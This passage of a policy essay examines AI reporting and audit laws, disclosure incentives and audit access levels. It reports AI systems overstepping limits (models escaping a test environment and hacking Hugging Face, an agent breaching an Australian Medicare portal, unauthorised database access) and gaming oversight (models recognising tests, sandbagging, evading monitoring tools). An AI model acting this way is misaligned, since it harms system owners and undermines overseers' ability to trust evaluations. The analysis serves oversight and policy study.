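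| Crossing 10^25 operations (EU) | Notice of the model | European Commission | Two weeks | The Commission publishes a list of models |
| Adopting or changing a framework (three states) | Framework and reasons for major changes | The public | 30 days after a major change in California and Illinois | Public, with redactions |
| Finalising a framework (EU code) | Full framework | AI Office | Five business days | Summary, where necessary |
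| Release (three states) | Transparency report | The public | By release | Public, with redactions |
| Release (EU code) | Full model report | AI Office | By release, with a possible extension | Summary, where necessary |
| Internal use (three states) | Summary of risk assessments | The state's designated office | Every three months by default | Confidential |
| Passage of time (EU code) | Updated report on the most capable models | AI Office | At least every six months | Summary, where necessary |
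| Critical safety incident (three states) | Date, reasons and short description | The state's designated office, plus the attorney general in Illinois | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Confidential, then anonymised totals |
| Imminent danger to life (three states) | The incident | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Depends on the authority |
| Serious incident (EU code) | Causes, harm and response | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Confidential |

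Attorneys general enforce the state laws, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services can also add reporting requirements by regulation, whereas California would need a new statute to do so. The Commission has the widest powers of the four. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines.

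### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 responds to what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench practices that don't work, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence first. It relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

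SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no right to test a model or inspect a company's records. Verification in California depends largely on employees who come forward and on the attorney general, who can sue over a false statement but must first suspect one. Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028.

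Singer and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. SB 53 would probably not require a report of such a break-in if it injured nobody and involved no deception of the developer, which is odd for a law meant to produce evidence about emerging risks. Other choices remain open, such as how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports officials should deal with first. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which must file them.

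### Who should see which reports

Kolt and colleagues wrote their proposal before any of the three state laws existed. The biggest difference is that under the proposal, developers would receive some of their rivals' reports, but only if they contributed their own. This condition gives companies a reason to take part and stops them from learning from their rivals' mistakes while hiding their own.

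Developers could exchange reports because sensitive details would stay confidential. An incident report to rivals would describe the dangerous use of a model but leave out its architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Developers could also remove their names from reports to one another, though Kolt and colleagues admit that a reader might recognise a company from the tests it ran. Government would receive the names, but a report on a model's biological capabilities might go only to the agencies that need it.

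The state laws keep incident reports confidential but create no system for developers to learn from each other's reports. California's officials can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but SB 53 doesn't provide for sharing them with other developers. If Tarn discovers that its model can fool a widely used monitoring tool, a rival that uses the same tool may learn about it only from an anonymised annual report, perhaps a year later. Rivals can fix such problems sooner only if companies share their findings voluntarily.

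Kolt and colleagues also worry that a duty to disclose test results could discourage companies from testing rigorously, since a company cannot report a danger it never looked for. They suggest legal safe harbours that would protect developers from liability arising from their own reports. SB 53's exemption for good-faith statements is much narrower. It protects a developer that was honestly mistaken about a risk, but not one that reports an incident and is then sued over the harm.

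One proposal for voluntary schemes is a kind of bond, which each developer would pay before joining and get back in stages for as long as it reported in good faith. No legislature has tried this, but it might help with schemes like the Hiroshima Process, which companies can leave without penalty.

### Reporting how AI builds AI

None of these duties directly requires a developer to report how much of its research its own models carry out. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework would give the federal government a closer look at this work while an administration task force led by Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

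The case for such a duty depends on what might happen if AI took over the research. Singer and colleagues say that California must respond to the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI fully automates AI research and capabilities may rise very quickly as a result. Quarterly reports could then be out of date before anyone read them. Outsiders would also want to know whether people still check the work. A company might keep the same number of researchers while its models design most of the experiments, and it would not have to disclose the change in a transparency report.

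SB 53's summaries of internal use overlap with the proposal but don't replace it. They cover assessments of catastrophic risk, so a developer that judged its automated research safe could report that judgement without disclosing the scale of the research. A useful report would need indicators that are hard to inflate or hide. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count, but officials would learn little from it about who chooses the experiments. They would learn more from the share of experiments run without prior human review, though companies would first have to agree on what counts as a review.

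### The federal position

No federal statute requires developers to file reports like those in SB 53. The federal government has instead sought access to the models themselves, through Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that the order directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, then design a process through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the final order cut the review period to 30 days, from 90 in a leaked draft. The post objects to keeping the details classified, because most laboratory employees have no security clearance and cannot learn how the system works.

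The administration reportedly finished the unpublished framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). As the title indicates, the think tank doesn't consider the system truly voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the programme amounts to compulsory licensing, a claim its author first made when Trump signed the order, and cites two later events as proof. The administration cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI then appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

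A developer may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review after seeing the government cut off access to a rival's model. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". Federal officials can examine an unreleased model much more closely than California officials can, but California's rules are public.

The administration has also tried to override state AI laws. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president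 nor the commission has the authority to do this. None of the main attempts has been a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observes, and SB 53 remains in force.

Pressure can still lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a weaker version based on notices, while lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending.

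Congress could override the state laws, and two representatives have been trying to agree on how. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July and went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws.

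In November Trahan proposed a federal floor instead, under which more protective state laws would survive. The House will have a Democratic majority from January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before then. Under a floor, it would be difficult to decide which state laws count as more protective. For example, if a federal law gave developers ten days to report every theft of model weights, New York's 72-hour rule would require faster reports but would cover only thefts that led to death or injury.

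### Objections from cost, secrecy and thresholds

The direct cost of overlapping reports is probably small for large developers, although companies object that it is too high. Even a team of 20 people at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, or 1.6% of revenue for a company that had just crossed the $500 million revenue threshold. Latham & Watkins expects that a developer already equipped for California and New York will need no significant new spending for Illinois until the state's audit requirement approaches. The larger burden may be the time reporting takes from the few engineers who understand a model well enough to describe its risks, especially in the week of a release.

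Developers would find different rules in every state harder to manage than three similar laws, and two of the three laws offer a partial remedy. California can accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting system in place of its own, and Illinois can do the same if the federal system also requires audits. Until such a system exists, a developer's simplest course is to follow the strictest rule everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard. Voters in the other 47 states had no say in it.

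A detailed report on a safeguard may also reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models. Redaction solves most of this problem, but it may also hide too much, because the developer decides what to remove and readers cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contains a valuable method or an embarrassing test result. The EU's approach of giving officials the full text avoids this, as long as they have enough time to read it.

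It also puts many companies' secrets in one place. A thief who broke into a regulator's files might find several developers' accounts of how their models evade monitoring. SB 53 limits access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to see them. It does not require anyone to hand over model weights, which would be more useful to a thief than a summary. These precautions are reasonable, but they make the reports less informative, and an official who receives only a summary may not be able to tell whether a company has missed something.

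Critics say the thresholds cover both too few models and too many. A company can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one and get similar abilities in some areas with far less computing, so a threshold of 10^26 operations will miss some dangerous models. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will also cover models that are no longer near the frontier. The California legislature recognised the first problem in SB 53, where it noted that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

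A test of what a model can do would match the risk better. But a developer would not know whether the law applied until it had trained the model, and might then dispute the test. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended law adopted California's numerical thresholds. The EU's numerical threshold, with exceptions in both directions, seems better suited to a technology that changes this quickly, though it gives the Commission more discretion.

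California has kept its numerical thresholds, but its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour thresholds based on computing power over those based on tests of a model's abilities, even where the tests would better indicate danger. The legislature would have to pass any change.

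## How complete the reports are and what they change

Since 2023, before most of the legal duties began, researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured how much AI developers disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the latest edition (December 2025), 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the developer tested for them, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

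Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asked companies to submit a report on their flagship model. Seven of the 13 companies in the final ranking did so. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers collected the information themselves.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
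| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

The average scores do not show a reliable trend. In 2024, companies could earn points by publishing new information in their submissions, and those that did gained many. In 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added indicators and made several others harder to meet. They also scored four companies for the first time, and two of these, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each.

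But a harder test probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, though all of them faced the same new indicators. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the top three scorers.

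Most companies publish the results of safety and capability tests, but few give enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Readers can therefore see a model's score without knowing whether the model was trained on the answers. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model.

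### The first year of filings under SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but outsiders cannot yet judge how complete developers' filings are because the incident reports and quarterly summaries are confidential. If the anonymised totals due in 2027 show no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing happened, nothing met the law's narrow definition, or developers failed to report.

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated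 California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous. It said the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked it. The company has no definitive way to measure such autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

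The dispute is some evidence that public reporting works, because an outside group could compare a promise with a release within days, without inside information. But OpenAI clarified its framework in the safety report it published with the model, and it is hard to hold a company to a promise if the company can explain on the day of the release what the promise meant.

In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, this time about OpenAI's Astra models. It said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation should be easier to settle than the first, because it concerns whether a document exists rather than what an ambiguous sentence means.

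No disclosure rule applied to a more serious event in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

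OpenAI lobbied against the law in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend it to models still in training. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also protect the company's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI could want both to extend the law's coverage and to protect its lead, but whatever its motives, the law does not cover models still in training.

California had to investigate the hack using other powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).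 The lawsuit calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a type of legal claim that long predates SB 53.

### Three months to report a breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. The Australian government did not hear about the hack from OpenAI until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

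Albanese also called the direct effects minor. A break-in that only exposes some files would probably not count as an incident under the American state laws. If a developer's model breaks into someone else's system, those laws don't require the developer to tell the owner.

The owner often needs the information first so that it can close the security hole, check what else the intruder touched and warn anyone affected. It can't do any of this while the developer is still deciding whether the event was serious, and in the meantime another agent or a criminal could use the same hole.

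A shorter deadline would not fix every cause of delay. A developer may be slow to notice what its agent did, decide whom to tell, or reach the right person. The recipient can be slow too, and needs to know what to do with an incident report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also found delays in Canberra, in the government's own emails and texts.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

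New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, and researchers have studied it more closely than any other reporting duty on algorithms. The law applies to employers, most of whom buy their software from someone else. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must pay an independent auditor to check the tool for racial and gender bias every year. It must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates.

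The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool advances 80 of 200 white applicants and 15 of 50 Black applicants. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. For tools that give scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

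Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 complies with the city's law by publishing it, but the published figure might help an applicant sue under federal law.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 students to look for the audits in autumn 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Among 391 employers, the researchers found 18 with a published audit and 13 with a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had published an audit.

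These numbers do not measure how many employers broke the law, because the duty applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies use the same software but give its output different weight, the law may require only one of them to get an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives a score, so the employer in effect decides whether the law applies.

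An employer without a published audit might therefore have no such tool, have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count only the employers that comply, because nobody knows how many have to. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

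Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall short of that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer might reasonably prefer a city fine of at most $1,500 a day per violation to publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

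In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a later and larger collection of 116 audits, published by November 2024, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a nine-in-386 chance of being low, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio.

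Missing data made many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the tool had screened some applicants whose race or sex the auditor did not know. Suppose the tool in the example also screened 20 applicants of unknown race. If all of them were Black and none advanced, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 15 out of 70 and the ratio would fall to 0.54. If all 20 advanced instead, the ratio would rise to 1.25. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are extreme. Under the same method, 70% of the ratios with known amounts of missing data could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% under a milder assumption.

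Some audits had little to do with real applicants. The law lets auditors use test data when they lack enough historical data, and in at least one case the auditor generated the scores with a random number function. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so a reader could not tell how the tool performed at the company that posted the audit.

The city caught few of these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law over its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

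The department mostly waited for complaints, but an applicant who never saw a notice would be unlikely to know to complain. Complaints also might not reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, operators misrouted 75% of them. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

Despite the lack of enforcement, the law led some employers to stop using hiring tools altogether, Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because human recruiters also discriminate and do not have to publish their impact ratios.

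### Why companies stay silent

A well-known argument in economics implies that reporting duties should rarely be necessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose that five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and that customers pay more for a safer model. If nobody publishes a score, customers assume that each developer has the average score of 50. The developer with 90 therefore publishes. The average of the other four is now 40, so the developer with 70 publishes too, which brings the average of the rest down to 30. This continues until only the developer with 10 is silent, and customers can infer that it has the lowest score.

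For this to happen, customers have to be able to trust a published score, and publishing must carry almost no expense or risk. A developer with a good score may keep quiet if publishing it would reveal a trade secret or invite a lawsuit. Customers also have to understand the score, care about it, and be suspicious when a developer publishes nothing, and in experiments many people aren't. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had volunteers play a disclosure game in a laboratory for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). The players with information disclosed it when it was favourable and often withheld it when it was not, and many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence.

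The assumption that fails most clearly in New York is that outsiders know which developers have something to disclose. Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. Suppose, for example, that safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but a quarter of developers have never run the test and cannot prove that they haven't. Developers that have run it will then publish only scores above about 33, so half of all developers stay silent. Half of the silent developers never ran the test and have an average score of 50, while the others ran it and average about 17, so a customer's best guess for a silent developer is about 33. A developer that scored 25 therefore gains by staying silent, because customers cannot distinguish it from those that never ran the test.

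The scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index also suggest that developers lose little by withholding information. If customers punished it heavily, the average would be much higher than 40.7. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that Wan and colleagues scored all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to pursue a high one. The top three scorers all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments may ask more questions than individual chatbot users do.

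A reporting duty can repair part of the argument by requiring every covered developer to state which tests it ran, even if it ran none. A developer with bad results would then have to lie to pass as one with no results. Developers could still choose not to run the tests, so some duties also require testing.

### Water reports that reduced violations

Requiring companies to publish information can improve what they do. A 1998 federal rule requires American water suppliers to give their customers an annual report on the contaminants in their water and any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must mail the report, while smaller ones can often use cheaper methods, such as printing it in a newspaper.

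Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared the change in violations at larger suppliers, which had to mail their reports, with the change at smaller ones. Anything that affected the whole state, such as a wet year or a new inspector, should have affected both groups. They estimated that the reports led the larger suppliers to reduce total violations by 30% to 44% and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

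Most households cannot switch water supplier, so the pressure must have come from something other than lost sales. Customers may have complained to local officials, or managers may have disliked mailing them a list of the supplier's failures. Large suppliers also differ from small ones in money and staff, and might have improved faster anyway. In a later study with Katrina Jessoe, Bennear and Olmstead found that some suppliers in the state avoided violations by taking extra samples so that the bad ones made up a smaller share, so some of the recorded improvement may not mean the water got cleaner.

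### Report cards that changed which patients had surgery

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery by hospital and by surgeon. New York's death rate after the operation, which officials adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992.

But a surgeon can improve a death rate without operating any better. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and ten very ill patients, of whom 12% die. The overall death rate is 3%. If the surgeon turns away the ten very ill patients, the rate falls to 2%, but those patients lose an operation that might have saved some of them. Adjusting the rate for how ill the patients are reduces the incentive to turn them away, but a surgeon can see signs of danger that never reach the state's database.

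*Is More Information Better?* (David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied elderly Americans on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme, from 1987 to 1994. It avoided the problem by including everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery, so surgeons' choices about whom to operate on did not affect who was counted. The study compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

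After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before surgery than those elsewhere. Their hospital costs in the previous year were about 4% to 5% lower than the comparison predicted. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%, and the extra operations went mainly to healthier patients. The report cards helped match sicker patients with suitable hospitals, but overall, costs rose and outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. The economists concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

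### What carries over to AI developers

The water reports had advantages that reports on AI lack. Regulators had already set limits for each contaminant, suppliers had to take samples on a schedule, and laboratories used standard methods, so a violation meant roughly the same thing in every town. Two AI developers can use different tests to report on the same risk, and each can choose a version of its model that makes the result look better. The water reports also arrived in the post, while Wright's students often could not find an audit in half an hour.

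AI developers have as much opportunity as surgeons to choose which cases their reports include, and they can do so without reporting anything false. A company that expects a model to do badly can use it only internally, where SB 53 requires no public transparency report. A chatbot operator that has to report on users in crisis could close their accounts, which would improve its figures but might leave those users worse off.

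Regulators can limit this by measuring a group that the company does not select, as Dranove and colleagues did with heart attack patients. For AI, they could require results for every model trained above a computing threshold, whether or not the company releases it. A chatbot operator's figures could include users whose accounts it later closed.

Switching chatbots is also much easier than switching water suppliers, so reports about faults that customers notice, such as invented facts or lost files, could affect sales. But a model that helps an attacker shut down a power grid can harm people who never use it and have no subscription to cancel. Customers who find the model useful may keep paying for it even after reading an alarming report. For risks of this kind, reports are more likely to change a developer's conduct if they reach someone with the power to demand changes.

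## Auditing the reports

A regulator who relies on a false report may leave a dangerous model on the market, so most proposals for overseeing AI developers include an audit. To find the flaw in Tarn's biological weapons test, the auditor needed access to Tarn's records, the skill to rerun the test, and a willingness to give bad news to a company that was probably paying for the audit.

### The steps of an audit

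An auditor and a developer first agree on what the auditor will examine. Tarn would probably suggest the model it is about to release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a misleading picture of the developer. Tarn's public chatbot might have strong safeguards while a version for one large customer has none, or while a thief could easily reach the servers that store the model's weights.

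The auditor also needs criteria for judging the evidence. Frontier AI has no detailed, generally accepted criteria yet. Auditors therefore have to rely heavily on the developer's own safety framework, so a company that promised little in its framework could pass easily.

The developer and the auditor next agree on what the auditor may see, whom it may interview and what it may publish. Developers now negotiate these terms separately with each evaluator and usually keep them confidential, so readers can't tell what an evaluator had to leave out. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts and want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do.

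Before testing, the auditor should write down the questions, the measurements and the score that counts as a failure. Otherwise, Tarn could see a gap of thirteen points and argue that the threshold should have been fifteen. The auditor then reruns some of the developer's tests, compares its documents with what its staff did, and confirms that customers use the model the auditor tested.

This work depends on records that staff made at the time. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without them. If Tarn's managers write down their reasons for a release only when the auditor asks, they already know how the release turned out.

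In its opinion, the auditor states its conclusions, its confidence in them, and anything it could not examine. Tarn can correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor should keep a record of Tarn's objections. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, the company's directors, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. The public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

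Researchers disagree about how auditors should handle faults that a developer fixes during the audit. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and developers to work together and allow for repairs before publication. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that the auditor should report the fault anyway, because a company that needed an auditor to find it has already failed to build a safe system. They would also be suspicious of a company whose own staff had never caught a safety failure. Publishing both the fault and the repair seems the better rule, although it gives companies a reason to hide faults from the auditor.

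Audit opinions also go out of date, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their models, filters and tools. Brundage and colleagues propose that each opinion list the conditions it depends on and lapse when any of those conditions changes.

### What each kind of access can show

With black-box access, an auditor can send questions to a model and read the answers but can't see how the model produced them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access. It points out that the auditor observes the real system's behaviour, and that black-box access carries fewer risks than access to the model's inner workings.

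Black-box tests are much better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. If users send a million similar requests a year, the model could answer about 1,000 of them. The calculation assumes that users phrase their requests as the auditor did, but an attacker keeps trying until some wording works.

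*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues for two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's weights and internal activity. It lets auditors calculate which changes to a request are most likely to defeat the safeguards, instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model to check for dangerous abilities it doesn't normally display. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, training data, documents and internal test results, which help auditors decide where to look.

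The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary but insufficient. It is harder to determine how much more access an auditor needs to check a particular claim.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the public model | That a fault exists in the product | Whether other faults exist, and whether the model or a separate filter refused a request |
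| Questions to versions without safeguards | What the model can do if the safeguards fail | Whether the developer has supplied the right version |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether stronger attacks or fine-tuning bring out hidden abilities | Whether the company has other, riskier models |
| Internal documents and decision records | Whether the company's account matches its own records | Whether the records are complete and staff follow the written rules |
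| Training records and data | Whether the model trained on the test questions, and how much computing power the developer recorded | Whether the developer left a training run out of the records |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | Anything that staff do not know or will not tell |

Developers have good reason to worry about giving auditors deeper access, because a stolen copy of the weights could be worth billions. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on the company's premises or on devices that it monitors. But auditors have to keep their questions secret, or the developer could train its next model on them. One possible solution is a secure computing environment that hides the model from the auditor and the questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, though only on small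 systems that no customer used.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much an auditor took on trust. A level 1 audit lasts a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one system. The auditor runs tests from outside, reads a limited set of internal documents and largely believes what the company says. In 2025, the non-profit evaluator METR carried out one of the first such audits, a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

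A level 2 audit takes months. The auditor interviews staff in several departments and repeats a sample of the company's tests. This can catch carelessness and selective reporting, and would probably have caught the flaw in Tarn's test. It would probably miss a well-planned fraud, because the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively lying.

A level 3 auditor would have access to every model, record and employee for several years, and could catch most concealment. Level 4 is for cases where even this is not enough, such as checking that the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections and test computer chips for tampering. Brundage and colleagues consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers.

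Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. A $1 million level 2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for large developers, though it could be for a small laboratory with a powerful model.

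The levels might also reduce a long-standing misunderstanding in financial auditing. The public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise less than that. A label can help only if people read it, and a company audited at level 1 has little reason to mention the level when it advertises itself as "independently audited".

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is good evidence about a model's everyday behaviour only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. If the model can recognise tests, a good result may show only how it behaves during tests.

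Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always passes the test, and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time by luck. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to about 17% (0.2 / 1.2). Now suppose that an unsafe model recognises the test 75% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It will pass 80% of the time, so after a pass the chance that the model is unsafe is still about 44% (0.8 / 1.8). A pass is then only weak evidence of safety, although a failure still shows that the model is unsafe.

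This problem already affects leading models. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. A related problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities and so appears less capable than it is.

Auditors can make tests look more like ordinary use, study the model's internal activity, or compare test results with the model's behaviour after release. Black-box access before release is not enough for any of these methods. Manheim and colleagues add that a developer who repeatedly tests a model against a simple audit could end up training it to pass the audit without making it safe.

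### The Gujarat experiment

Factories can also cut their pollution just for the day of an inspection. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could turn on its pollution controls just before they arrived. But the auditors themselves were a bigger problem.

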